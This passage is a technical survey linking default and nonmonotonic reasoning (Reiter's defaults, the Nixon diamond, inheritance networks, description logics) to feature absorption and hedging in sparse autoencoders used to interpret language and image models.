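One could instead rewrite line 1 as "every bird that is not a penguin, an ostrich or a kiwi flies". The list would also have to include newly hatched birds, birds with broken wings and birds covered in oil. Even a complete list would be hard to use, because the program would have to prove that a bird was none of these things before concluding that it flew. Antoniou's *A Tutorial on Default Logics* illustrates the difficulty with a rule for German football: a game takes place unless there is snow in the stadium. The organizers need to be able to assume there will be no snow,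 because if they had to establish it in advance, they could never schedule a game in winter.

Classical logic cannot represent default assumptions because it is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If "Rita is a bird" is enough to prove that Rita flies, the proof still holds after we add that Rita is a penguin, so reasoning with exceptions has to be nonmonotonic.

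### Reiter's default rule

The best-known nonmonotonic logic is default logic. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treats conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default rule has three parts, a prerequisite, a justification and a consequent:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

If x is known to be a bird (the prerequisite), and it is consistent with everything believed so far that x flies (the justification), then the program concludes that x flies (the consequent). It can apply this rule to a bird named Rita without proving that she can fly, as long as it has no proof that she can't.

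A default does not have to describe what usually happens. Antoniou's examples include the presumption of innocence, under which a court assumes that an accused person is innocent unless shown otherwise. The rule exists because convicting an innocent person would be very bad, so it would be sensible even if most defendants were guilty.

A set of beliefs that results from applying the defaults as far as possible is called an extension. Antoniou computes extensions with two lists. "In" contains everything believed so far, and "Out" contains statements that must never appear in In. The procedure is as follows:

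1. Put the facts into In, along with everything that follows from them by ordinary logic. Leave Out empty.
2. Find an unused default whose prerequisite is in In and whose justification In does not contradict.
3. Add its consequent to In, with whatever follows from it, and add the negation of its justification to Out.
4. Repeat until no more defaults apply. If the two lists have nothing in common, In is an extension.

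Suppose the facts are that Rita is a robin, that Percy is a penguin, that robins and penguins are birds, and that no penguin flies. The set In starts with these facts and their consequences, including "Percy does not fly". The default applies to Rita, so "Rita flies" goes into In and "Rita does not fly" into Out. It does not apply to Percy because, although he meets the prerequisite, In already contradicts the justification. No other default is left, so there is exactly one extension, in which Rita flies and Percy doesn't. If Rita is later found to be a penguin, rerunning the procedure will no longer produce the conclusion that she flies.

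This works because "no penguin flies" is a strict fact, and exceptions often have exceptions of their own. Antoniou gives an example from biology: molluscs typically have shells, but cephalopods, a group of molluscs that includes squid, do not. Antoniou makes the statement about cephalopods strict. The nautilus, however, is a cephalopod with a shell, so a careful builder would use two defaults:

Mollusc(x) : Shell(x) / Shell(x)

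Cephalopod(x) : ¬Shell(x) / ¬Shell(x)

A squid called Sid is both a cephalopod and a mollusc. Either default can apply first and block the other, so there are two extensions, and Sid has a shell in one of them. Neither default gives information about cephalopods priority over information about molluscs in general. The builder can get the right answer by adding "x is not a cephalopod" to the justification of the mollusc default, but this brings back the list of exceptions that defaults were meant to avoid.

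### The Nixon diamond

Sid's case has an obvious right answer. In the most famous example of conflicting defaults, the right answer is unclear. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The four links form a diamond, with Nixon at the bottom and pacifism at the top. The procedure gives a different result depending on which default it applies first:

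| | Quaker default first | Republican default first |
|---|---|---|
| In at the start | Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican | The same |
| Added to In | Nixon is a pacifist | Nixon is not a pacifist |
| Added to Out | Nixon is not a pacifist | Nixon is a pacifist |
| The other default | Cannot apply, because In contradicts its justification | Cannot apply, for the same reason |
| Extension | Nixon is a pacifist | Nixon is not a pacifist |

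A credulous reasoner draws as many conclusions as it can. In the version described by Brachman and Levesque (2005), it chooses one of the extensions arbitrarily. Other versions compute both extensions but never combine conclusions from one with conclusions from the other. A skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist, though it still concludes that he is a Quaker.

Skepticism seems right for Nixon but too cautious for Sid. Knowing that Sid is a squid is good reason to expect Sid to have no shell, and a reasoner that draws no conclusion doesn't use that information.

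Some sets of defaults have no extension. An example is the single rule "if it is consistent to assume that Rita flies, conclude that she doesn't". Applying the rule puts "Rita does not fly" into both In and Out, so the result fails the final check. The procedure can't skip the rule either, because it has to continue until no default applies. A set of defaults always has an extension if each default's justification is the same as its consequent, as in the rules for birds, Quakers and Republicans.

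### Why the nearest ancestor is not always the right one

Early systems had a simpler way to handle exceptions. To find a property of a node, the program searched upward from that node and took the first value it found. This works in a tree. A search that starts from Percy finds "does not fly" at penguin and stops before it reaches "flies" at bird. Two systems of the late 1970s, FRL and NETL, extended this idea to networks in which a node could have several parents.

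When a node has several parents, its nearest ancestor can be the wrong one to inherit from. Suppose Percy's node points to emperor penguin, which points to penguin, which points to bird. The path from Percy to "does not fly" has three links and the path to "flies" has four, so the shorter path gives the right answer. Now an editor who knows only that Percy is a bird adds a direct link from Percy to bird. The path to "flies" now has two links, so the program concludes that Percy flies, even though the new link is true and the network already implied it.

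Deleting redundant links, as Grandien and colleagues do with their graphs of neural features, would fix this case but not the Nixon diamond, where both paths have two links. A program that looks for the shortest path will either pick one arbitrarily or report that Nixon both is and is not a pacifist. If someone then inserts "Californian Republican" between Nixon and Republican, the path through Quaker becomes the shorter one and Nixon becomes a pacifist. The answer changes because one branch of the network became more detailed, even though nobody learned anything about Nixon's views.

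David Touretzky solved both problems in *The Mathematics of Inheritance Systems* (1986) by replacing the number of links with a measure called inferential distance. One class is nearer to Percy than another if there is a path from Percy through the first class to the second. Penguin is nearer than bird because a path runs from Percy through penguin to bird, and adding shortcuts does not change this. Information from the nearer class overrides information from the farther one. By the same test, cephalopod is nearer to Sid than mollusc, so Sid has no shell.

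Inferential distance favors the more specific of two classes only when the network contains a path through one to the other. There is no path from Nixon through Quaker to Republican, or through Republican to Quaker, so neither class overrides the other and the program can recognize the conflict as real.

### The clash of intuitions

Most researchers in the field accepted that specific information should win, but they could not agree on exactly when it does. In 1987 Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, in *A Clash of Intuitions*, compared several systems that all handled redundant links and the Nixon diamond correctly, and found that they gave different answers for other networks. One disagreement concerns these two:

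| | Elephant network | Marine network |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Clyde | George |
| Classes the individual belongs to | Royal elephant and African elephant | Chaplain and marine |
| Wider class above both | Elephant | Man |
| Default for the wider class | Elephants are gray | Men drink beer |
| Exception | Royal elephants are not gray | Chaplains do not drink beer |

Erik Sandewall argued that Clyde is clearly not gray, since African elephants are gray only because they are elephants, and the network has more specific information about royal elephants. Touretzky's original system treats Clyde's color as ambiguous. It lets royal elephant override elephant only on paths that royal elephant could interrupt, and royal elephant can't interrupt the path from Clyde through African elephant to elephant. Sandewall proposed a more permissive rule, now called off-path preemption, under which royal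 elephant overrides elephant if it lies on at least one path from Clyde to elephant.

Sandewall's rule gives the intuitive answer for Clyde, but it also implies that George does not drink beer, which is much less obvious. Marines and chaplains are both unusual groups of men, and if marines drink far more than other men, George probably drinks too. The two networks have the same shape, so a rule based only on shape must treat Clyde and George alike. Anyone who is sure about Clyde but unsure about George is using knowledge about elephants and marines that the networks do not contain.

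Even if a method correctly recovered every link and exception in a hierarchy extracted from a neural network, the graph would not always determine which properties a child concept should inherit.

A builder could add a direct link from marine to beer drinker. Touretzky and colleagues note that this link would be redundant for marines in general, who already count as beer drinkers because they are men, but would supply extra evidence about George. Redundant links can therefore carry information, which is a reason to be careful about deleting them automatically.

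Another disagreement is about the direction of inheritance. On the downward view, subclasses inherit properties from their class. On the upward view, the program builds an argument from the individual or subclass upward. The two views can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that the members of a club are typically both Quakers and Republicans, and that the club has a youth branch. It is then ambiguous whether the club's members are pacifists. A credulous upward reasoner can conclude that members of the club are pacifists and members of the youth branch are not, although nothing in the network distinguishes the two. A downward reasoner can't do this, because the branch gets its properties from the club.

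That favors the downward view. The upward view gives the more natural answer if we add that members of the youth branch are typically not Republicans. They are still Quakers, and the argument against their pacifism no longer applies, so it seems reasonable to conclude that they are pacifists. A skeptical upward reasoner draws this conclusion, but a skeptical downward reasoner does not, because it has reached no conclusion about the club and so the branch has nothing to inherit.

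Skeptics also disagree among themselves. Suppose that pacifists are typically anti-military, that football fans typically are not, and that Nixon is a football fan. The skeptical system that Horty, Thomason and Touretzky published in the same year draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. The argument that he is anti-military depends on his being a pacifist, so the system discards it. Nothing now opposes the argument from football, and the system concludes that Nixon is not anti-military. A more cautious skeptic would object that Nixon might be a pacifist, and so might be anti-military. A credulous reasoner has three extensions to consider:

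- Nixon is a pacifist and is anti-military.
- Nixon is a pacifist and is not anti-military.
- Nixon is not a pacifist and is not anti-military.

The extensions contain different conclusions about the military, so a cautious skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion about it. In 1987 nobody knew whether a program could apply this form of reasoning without first computing every extension.

Researchers even disagreed about what counts as a contradiction. "Elephants are gray" and "elephants are not gray" are consistent in classical logic as long as there are no elephants. In default logic they are consistent even if there are elephants, because one elephant may be gray and another not. Touretzky's system rejects the pair because the typical elephant cannot be both gray and not gray.

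Touretzky and colleagues suggest there may be no single "best" approach, just as there are alternative logics. They also support Sandewall's proposal to catalog troublesome networks for testing new systems. Later work added to the disputes. Schlechta and Makinson (1992), in *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance*, found that quite simple diagrams cause difficulties for the competing approaches. Touretzky, Thomason and Horty, in *A Skeptic's Menagerie*, examined cases such as a chicken with a jet pack (an exception to an exception) and found that small differences in how a system constructs its arguments can greatly change both its conclusions and its speed.

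### The cost of computing inheritance

In a strict network, a program can check whether Percy is an animal by following links upward, in time proportional to the number of links. Exceptions can make the problem much harder. Selman and Levesque (1993), in *The Complexity of Path-Based Defeasible Inheritance*, proved that inheritance as Touretzky defined it is NP-hard, even for networks without ambiguity. No algorithm can therefore solve it efficiently in every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

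Part of the difficulty is the number of paths. A chain of 20 diamonds, each offering two ways up, has 2²⁰ paths from bottom to top, or just over a million. A program can check whether some path exists without listing them all, so the number alone wouldn't make the problem hard. But with exceptions, whether one path counts can depend on which other paths count.

The choice between upward and downward reasoning turns out to matter a great deal here:

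| Task | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Strict inheritance | Proportional to the number of links |
| Upward skeptical inheritance (Horty, Thomason and Touretzky) | Polynomial time |
| Downward inheritance, skeptical or credulous | NP-hard |
| Whether a statement holds in some extension, in propositional default logic | Complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger |

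Ensuring that subclasses always agree with their parents therefore takes more computing time. These are worst-case results, and a shallow taxonomy with a few exceptions would probably cause no trouble, but a method that works on a small network may not scale.

### Brachman's objection to cancellation

All of these systems are designed to determine which defaults to cancel. In 1985 Ronald Brachman objected to cancellation itself in his article *I Lied about the Trees*. The title comes from a riddle that asks what is big and gray, has a trunk and lives in the trees. The answer is an elephant, and the riddler admits to lying about the trees.

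Brachman objected that when a network allows unrestricted cancellation, no property is necessary for membership in a concept. Suppose the elephant node lists four legs, a trunk and gray skin, all as defaults. The network can then represent a three-legged elephant, as its builders wanted, but it can also represent an elephant that has no trunk or one that is small and green. No description of an object can therefore show that it is not an elephant. A builder could even put giraffe under elephant and cancel everything that didn't fit, and the program would have no grounds for rejecting the link.

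The properties are not sufficient either. Something with four legs, a trunk and gray skin might be an elephant, or it might belong to another class with those defaults. So the program can't classify anything itself, and someone has to draw the link from Clyde to the elephant class.

Brachman considered the effect on composite concepts even more serious. People constantly make new concepts out of old ones, such as "a triangle with two equal sides" or "an elephant with three legs". The meaning of each phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. If "three sides" is only a default for triangles, then a triangle with two equal sides may have five sides, and the phrase no longer picks out a definite class. A builder can add a node with that name, but the program cannot work out from the name what belongs there.

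Elephants, like many other animals and everyday objects, seem to have no definition, so a network can represent them accurately with only defaults. But triangles, legal categories and the medical concept of an injury to the hand have fairly clear definitions. A builder who knows these definitions still can't state them in a notation that allows only defaults.

The links that Grandien and colleagues draw between neural features are even looser. In the systems Brachman criticizes, Percy is still a bird after the program cancels "flies". But the 0.9 threshold that Grandien and colleagues use allows exceptions to the membership link itself, and their graph doesn't record which inputs are exceptions.

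### Strict links in description logics

One response, used in description logics, is to keep definitions strict and leave defaults out of them. These languages grew out of Brachman's KL-ONE, and Weida (1991), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Definitional Taxonomies*, surveys the early ones under the name "terminological" systems. In these systems, whatever holds of a concept holds of all its descendants without exception, so a program can use a concept's definition to work out where it belongs in the hierarchy, a process called classification.

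Weida's example of a definition is that a woman is a human who is female. This condition is both necessary and sufficient, so a program that knows only that Liz is human and female can conclude that she is a woman. Definitions can also build on one another:

Woman ≡ Human ⊓ Female

Mother ≡ Woman ⊓ ∃hasChild.Human

FemaleParent ≡ Human ⊓ Female ⊓ ∃hasChild.Human

The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃hasChild.Human describes anything that has at least one human child. If one builder defines Mother and another gives FemaleParent an equivalent definition, the classifier will infer that the two concepts are the same, even if nobody linked them. A network in which every property can be cancelled cannot support this inference.

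Strictness also exposes some mistakes. If a builder states that every mollusc has a shell, that every cephalopod is a mollusc and that no cephalopod has a shell, the classifier reports that the class of cephalopods must be empty. The builder then has to fix one of the three statements.

Weida describes how such a system can still store a default as a note attached to a concept. The strict part of the elephant concept requires only that an elephant's color be a color, so a pink elephant doesn't contradict it. The note gives gray as the color to assume if none is specified. However, the default plays no role in classification. The logic also has no rule for choosing between conflicting notes, so whoever writes the program that reads them has to decide how to handle Nixon's case.

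Builders who need the exceptions inside the logic can create extra classes, such as FlyingBird and FlightlessBird, and put penguin under the latter. This is safe, but a builder has to know in advance which of these classes each subclass belongs under. If the ontology records only that Rita is a bird, the program can't infer whether she flies.

### Typicality operators

In the 1990s Franz Baader and Bernhard Hollunder showed that adding Reiter's defaults directly to a description logic can make reasoning undecidable, meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to answer every question. They avoided this by applying defaults only to individuals that have names in the knowledge base. A default about birds would then apply to Rita but not to an unnamed bird that, according to the knowledge base, lives in her nest.

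Laura Giordano and colleagues took a different approach in a logic called ALC+T. They added an operator, T, that selects the most typical members of a class. (Researchers have since applied typicality logics to neural networks too.) The penguin example becomes:

Penguin ⊑ Bird

T(Bird) ⊑ Flies

T(Penguin) ⊑ ¬Flies

The symbol ⊑ means "is a subclass of". These statements are consistent even if there are penguins. A typical penguin is a bird and does not fly, so it can't be a typical bird. Exceptions concern only what is typical. The link from penguin to bird remains strict and can still be used for classification, which answers Brachman's main complaint.

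The operator alone does not produce default conclusions. Knowing that Rita is a bird doesn't show that she is a *typical* bird, so the program can't conclude that she flies. Giordano and colleagues therefore introduced a stronger version, which considers only situations where as many things as possible are typical. This lets the program conclude that Rita flies, but the best upper bound they proved on the stronger version's complexity was co-NEXP^NP. Reasoning in the original version is in EXPTIME, which is already exponential in the worst case but no harder than reasoning in the underlying description logic.

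Another method, rational closure, gives default conclusions without raising the complexity above EXPTIME. It ranks classes by how exceptional they are. Suppose that typical birds fly, typical birds have feathers, and typical penguins do not fly. An ordinary bird can satisfy all three defaults, so birds get rank 0. To satisfy them, a penguin would have to both fly and not fly, so penguins get rank 1. When the program reasons about penguins, it drops all the rank 0 defaults and keeps only those of rank 1, so it correctly stops assuming that penguins fly.

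Unfortunately, it also no longer infers that they have feathers. The default about feathers has nothing to do with flying, but it has the same rank as the default that caused the conflict, so it drops both. Researchers call this the drowning problem. Touretzky's networks don't have it, because each property has its own path and an exception about flying doesn't affect the path to feathers.

A refinement called lexicographic closure keeps as many defaults as it can, so penguins inherit feathers again. It does this partly by counting how many defaults each possible conclusion would violate. For Nixon, either conclusion violates one default, so the program doesn't decide whether he is a pacifist. But if the knowledge base defines a pacifist as someone who opposes all wars, and an editor adds that Quakers typically oppose all wars, denying Nixon's pacifism violates two defaults and accepting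 it violates only one. The program then concludes that Nixon is a pacifist, although the editor has only restated the old rule.

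## Parent features that do not fire on their subclasses

In all the systems for handling defaults, a penguin that doesn't fly is still a bird. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), however, may have a feature that fires on robins, herons and gulls, and that anyone would label "bird", but that doesn't fire on text about penguins. In this case, called hard absorption, a penguin feature fires instead, and its decoder direction includes the component that the bird feature should have supplied. In soft absorption, the bird feature still fires on penguins, but more weakly than it should.

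### The word "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found and named the failure using a spelling task, chosen here because a word's first letter is unambiguous. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the model's activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They then took the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's and compared the two as detectors. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection with about 16,000 or 65,000 features per SAE.

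No SAE's first-letter features matched the probes. In SAEs that allowed few active features per token, these features were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs that allowed many, they missed fewer words but fired more often on words that start with other letters.

One feature at layer 3 looked like a good detector of words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. The feature that fired instead responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

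The "short" feature points only slightly towards S, with a cosine of 0.12 to the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main feature, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, the model's preference for S over other letters fell far more than when they switched off any other feature. When they first removed the S component from the feature's direction, switching off the remainder had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the S component that the "short" feature had absorbed.

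To count such cases, *A is for Absorption* looked for words that the probe classified correctly but all the main features for that letter missed. A word counted as absorbed if one other feature affected the model's answer much more than the rest and also pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The paper found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low because it leaves out words for which several features share the absorbed direction and words on which the main feature fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, and switching off a feature at the word itself changes little.

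Later tests relax these limits. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the version in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests. This version measures how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction, without switching any features off. Its results are more consistent across layers, but they no longer show that the model uses the contribution. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts in GPT-2. This matters here because "short" belongs with other words beginning with S only by its spelling, unlike an animal in a taxonomy.

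### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose an SAE processes 1,000 tokens about birds, 50 of them about penguins. The activations are *b* for an ordinary bird and *b* + *p* for a penguin, where *b* and *p* are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Two solutions reconstruct every token perfectly:

| | Separate features | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the penguin feature | *p* | *b* + *p* |
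| Active on the 950 other bird tokens | Bird | Bird |
| Active on the 50 penguin tokens | Bird and penguin | Penguin only |
| Total activation | 950 + 2 × 50 = 1,050 | 950 + 50 = 1,000 |
| Share of all bird tokens on which the bird feature fires | 100% | 95% |
| Share of penguin tokens on which it fires | 100% | 0% |

Since the reconstruction error is zero in both columns, the sparsity term favors the absorbed solution. The resulting bird feature still looks excellent. Its recall, the share of bird tokens on which it fires, is 95%, and a check of 20 random bird tokens would have about a one in three chance of including no penguins.

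Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, with a number δ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption. The bird feature's encoder direction becomes *b* − δ*p*, so on a penguin token it fires with strength 1 − δ. The penguin feature's decoder direction becomes *p* + δ*b*, which supplies the missing part of *b*. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the average activation is

P(penguin) × (2 − δ) + P(other bird)

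This falls steadily as δ rises, as long as penguins occur. In the example, half absorption gives a penalty of 1,025. The proof assumes that the penguin feature's direction can be longer than 1, which many SAEs don't allow. With the length fixed at 1, the penguin feature has to fire with strength √2 to reproduce *b* + *p*. The penalty for full absorption is then about 1,021, still less than 1,050.

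The proof shows that absorption lowers the loss within this family of solutions, but not that training will find an absorbing solution. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does, using artificial data made from four features. When the four occurred independently, a four-feature SAE recovered them all. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child and still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

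Dorrell (2026) reaches a broader result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, without assuming how the data arose. In an optimal dictionary with the usual penalty on total activation, no feature fires only when another does, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. If "labrador" fires only when "dog" does, some small change to the pair will lower the loss. Dorrell tested this on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violation among about 14 million pairs of features on the web text used to train it. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and tended to be hierarchical. For example, a feature for French loan words fired across much of French Wikipedia, including everywhere a feature for words like "as" fired.

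A perfect parent-child link in an extracted graph may therefore reflect a difference between the text used to train the SAE and the text used to build the graph. But the theorem doesn't rule out imperfect links that pass a threshold of 0.9, because a few tokens on which the child fires alone can be enough to satisfy Dorrell's condition.

These arguments apply whenever one concept hardly ever occurs without the other, even if the child is not a kind of the parent. For example, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates absorption with India and Asia, where India is part of Asia rather than a kind of Asia.

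### Absorbed penguins and flightless penguins

An exception to a default stops penguins from inheriting flight but still classes them as birds. In absorption, the bird feature does not fire on penguins, so the sign that they are birds is missing. This has no bearing on whether penguins fly.

The exceptions also arise for different reasons. A builder makes penguins an exception because they are unusual birds, but absorption doesn't depend on a subclass being unusual, and a robin feature could absorb "bird" just as easily. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Sue" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", a typical girl's name, because the larger dictionary had room for a separate Lily feature.

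A symbolic network also records each exception explicitly, as a cancelled property or a more specific default, so anyone reading the network can find it. A graph built from co-activation has no such record when the penguin feature absorbs the bird feature. The probability that the bird feature is active given that the penguin feature is active falls to zero, so the rule draws no link between them. The penguin feature's decoder direction still contains the bird direction *b*, but a graph based only on which features fire ignores this evidence.

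### What a probe can still find

In the absorbed solution, the SAE perfectly reconstructs the activations for penguin tokens, so those activations must still contain the bird direction. In the spelling experiments, which used a real model, the probe likewise found S in the activations for "short", and the model used it. The hierarchy read off the SAE therefore doesn't match what the network represents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term in the loss is directly tied to the model's behavior. Researchers add the sparsity term, which is the term that rewards absorption.

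Dorrell draws the same conclusion about SAEs that split a general concept into narrow ones. The splitting is probably not evidence that neural networks lack hierarchies, because an SAE would split up a hierarchy even if the network had one.

But a silent bird feature doesn't prove absorption. The same silence would result if the network really didn't represent penguins as birds, in which case the fault would be the network's. A probe can help to separate the two cases:

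| Bird feature on penguin tokens | Bird probe on penguin tokens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Detects "bird" | Absorption: the extracted hierarchy is wrong |
| Silent | Finds nothing | The network may not represent these penguins as birds, or not in a form the probe can detect |
| Weak | Detects "bird" | Possibly soft absorption |

The researcher should leave penguins out of the probe's training data. Otherwise the probe can learn to recognize penguins separately and label them "bird" even if they share nothing with other birds. To show that the network uses what the probe finds, the researcher still needs an intervention, such as switching off the "short" feature. The researcher also has to test the model's answers to find out whether it will say that a penguin is a bird, or give it a bird's properties.

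### Splitting and hedging

Absorption is closely related to feature splitting, in which several narrow features in a larger SAE replace a broad feature in a smaller one. One Gemma Scope SAE has separate features for words beginning with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", but no single feature for both. Chanin and colleagues consider this fairly harmless because the two features are easy to find and together cover the concept. They detect splitting by adding features to a probe one at a time and checking whether F1 rises by more than 0.03. Dorrell treats absorption as splitting in which one of the narrow features means "none of the others", so that a feature labelled "bird" represents only birds that have no feature of their own.

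Confusingly, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for the opposite outcome, in which a general fruit feature replaces the features for apple, banana and pear. They calculate when this pays. If *k* kinds of fruit are present, separate features cost λ*k*, where λ is the price of one active feature. A single fruit feature costs only λ but leaves an error of α²*k*, where α measures how much each fruit differs from the shared direction. The single feature is at least as cheap when

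λ ≥ α²*k* / (*k* − 1)

With two fruits and α² = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. With one fruit there is no threshold, because a single apple feature is penalized no more than a fruit feature and leaves no error. The formula therefore applies to a bowl of mixed fruit, but not to a token about one penguin.

Hedging is a different fault that occurs when an SAE has too few features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that a feature will then mix in part of a related concept that has no feature of its own. Suppose the SAE in the bird example has a bird feature but no penguin feature, and the bird feature always fires with strength 1. If its direction is exactly *b*, the squared error is 0 for ordinary birds and 1 for each penguin, or 50 in total. If its direction is *b* + 0.05*p*, the error is 0.0025 for each of the 950 ordinary birds and 0.9025 for each of the 50 penguins,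 or 47.5 in total. Adding a little of the penguin direction to the bird feature therefore reduces the reconstruction error. Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help, because every penguin is a bird, so the mixture doesn't make the feature fire more often.

To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old features lost components that the new ones had taken over. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the widest they tried. In one case, they added a single feature, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most tracked "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets, but also other files.

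Changing the dictionary size can't fix both absorption and hedging. A narrower SAE has less absorption because fewer child concepts have features of their own, but more hedging for the same reason.

### Seven scores for a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues ask more broadly what a good hierarchy of features would look like. They take their requirements partly from work on semantic networks and taxonomies and partly from research on SAEs. Each requirement has a score:

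| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| A feature stands for one coherent concept | How similar the images are on which it fires |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| The children of one parent belong together | How similar the children's typical images are |
| An active child implies an active parent | Share of the child's images on which the parent fires |
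| The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of their shared images on which this holds |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's images on which at least one child fires |
| The parent's strength rises with its children's | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

The fourth score detects hard absorption and is the closest of the seven to membership implication. None of the seven concerns property inheritance. The fifth and seventh are meant to detect soft absorption. Suppose a penguin feature fires on four pictures with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the bird feature fires on the same pictures with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1. The fourth score is 100% because the bird feature is active whenever the penguin feature is. But the bird feature is at least as strong as the penguin feature on only two of the four pictures, and the rank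 correlation is −1 because the bird feature weakens as the penguin feature strengthens.

Chanin and colleagues had already produced this pattern, which they call partial absorption, in artificial data. They varied the parent's true strength and found that, when the child was present, the parent feature fired at only 0.22 for a true strength of 1 and did not fire at all for a true strength of 0.75. Partial absorption also appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

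Grandien and colleagues compared six types of SAE on images, using embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2 and activations from inside Gemma-4 E2B, a model that handles both text and images. These are the average sizes of the graphs for CLIP:

| SAE type | Features in the graph | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (TopK) | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE, with fixed groups of features | 974 | 3 |
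| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE, with a built-in tree | 6,137 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | No graph | – |

Most of the hierarchies are shallow. In the ordinary SAE's graph, children were usually more specific than their parents and siblings resembled each other, so the SAE had learned features that could form a sensible hierarchy. But the activation strengths of parents and children were largely inconsistent, and an active parent seldom had an active child.

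The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity limits did best on co-activation and was the only type with substantial depth. Some of that depth may be repetition, since about 1,700 of its features were active together with their closest sibling on more than half of the images that activated either one. This overlap was most common at the lower levels. The version with nested dictionaries reduced hard absorption, but its features were mostly abstract, and child features were about as likely to be less specific than their parents as more specific.

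H-SAE's parents nearly always score as more specific than their children, partly because of how specificity is measured. The score is based on how similar a feature's images are, so a feature that fires on a random mixture counts as very abstract. Many H-SAE children fired on such mixtures. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while its children had no clear connection with either. The result is better evidence that the children are incoherent than that the hierarchy is inverted.

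Soft absorption appeared in every type that produced a usable graph. The average correlation between parents and children was positive, but each type had a substantial number of parents that weakened as their children strengthened. These negative correlations are stronger evidence of absorption than a child feature exceeding its parent, which can happen without absorption when the activations contain more of the refinement than of the shared component. For example, if a bird's vector is (3, 4), with the animal component first, the correct strengths are 3 for the parent and 4 for the child.

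The trends were similar for all three image models, and Grandien and colleagues infer that SAE training causes these failures more than the underlying models do. This fits the theoretical arguments about sparsity. However, they tested only images and gave Gemma-4 no text, so a language model's features for birds might behave differently.

A more serious limit is that, in every graph except H-SAE's, the 0.9 threshold rules out a link between "bird" and a penguin feature that has fully absorbed it, so the pair can't lower any score. The scores therefore cover only the links that survived hard absorption and don't measure how many it removed. They also rely on similarity between image embeddings instead of human judgment, although on ImageNet, a hand-labelled image collection, the specificity measure ranked the child as more specific in 94% of pairs.

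### Training changes and their costs

The Matryoshka SAE is the best-tested remedy for hard absorption. Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption with it on Gemma-2-2B than with ordinary SAEs. However, it takes longer to train and its reconstruction is slightly worse. It is also prone to hedging, because the smallest of its nested dictionaries is in effect a narrow SAE. The hedging study concludes that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

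Absorption subtracts some of the penguin direction from the bird feature's encoder, and hedging adds some. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore tried to make the two cancel out by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect features. For Gemma-2-2B they used five nested dictionaries and multiplied the weight by a fixed factor at each step inward. A factor of about 0.75, which gives the smallest dictionary a weight of 0.32, beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on probing, feature splitting and one concept-removal test, and absorption stayed low. Higher factors did better on a second test meant to measure concept removal, and the researchers could not explain why. They don't expect any single weight to suit every parent and child.

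Building the tree into the SAE, as Muchane and colleagues do, rules out hard absorption between a parent and its own children, but a penguin feature at the top level could still absorb a bird feature beside it. Their training also penalizes overlap between one feature's encoder direction and another's decoder direction. One might expect this to discourage absorption, since the penguin feature's decoder contains *b*. But in the construction from the proof, the overlap is

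(*b* − δ*p*) · (*p* + δ*b*) = δ − δ = 0

whatever the value of δ, so the penalty makes no difference.

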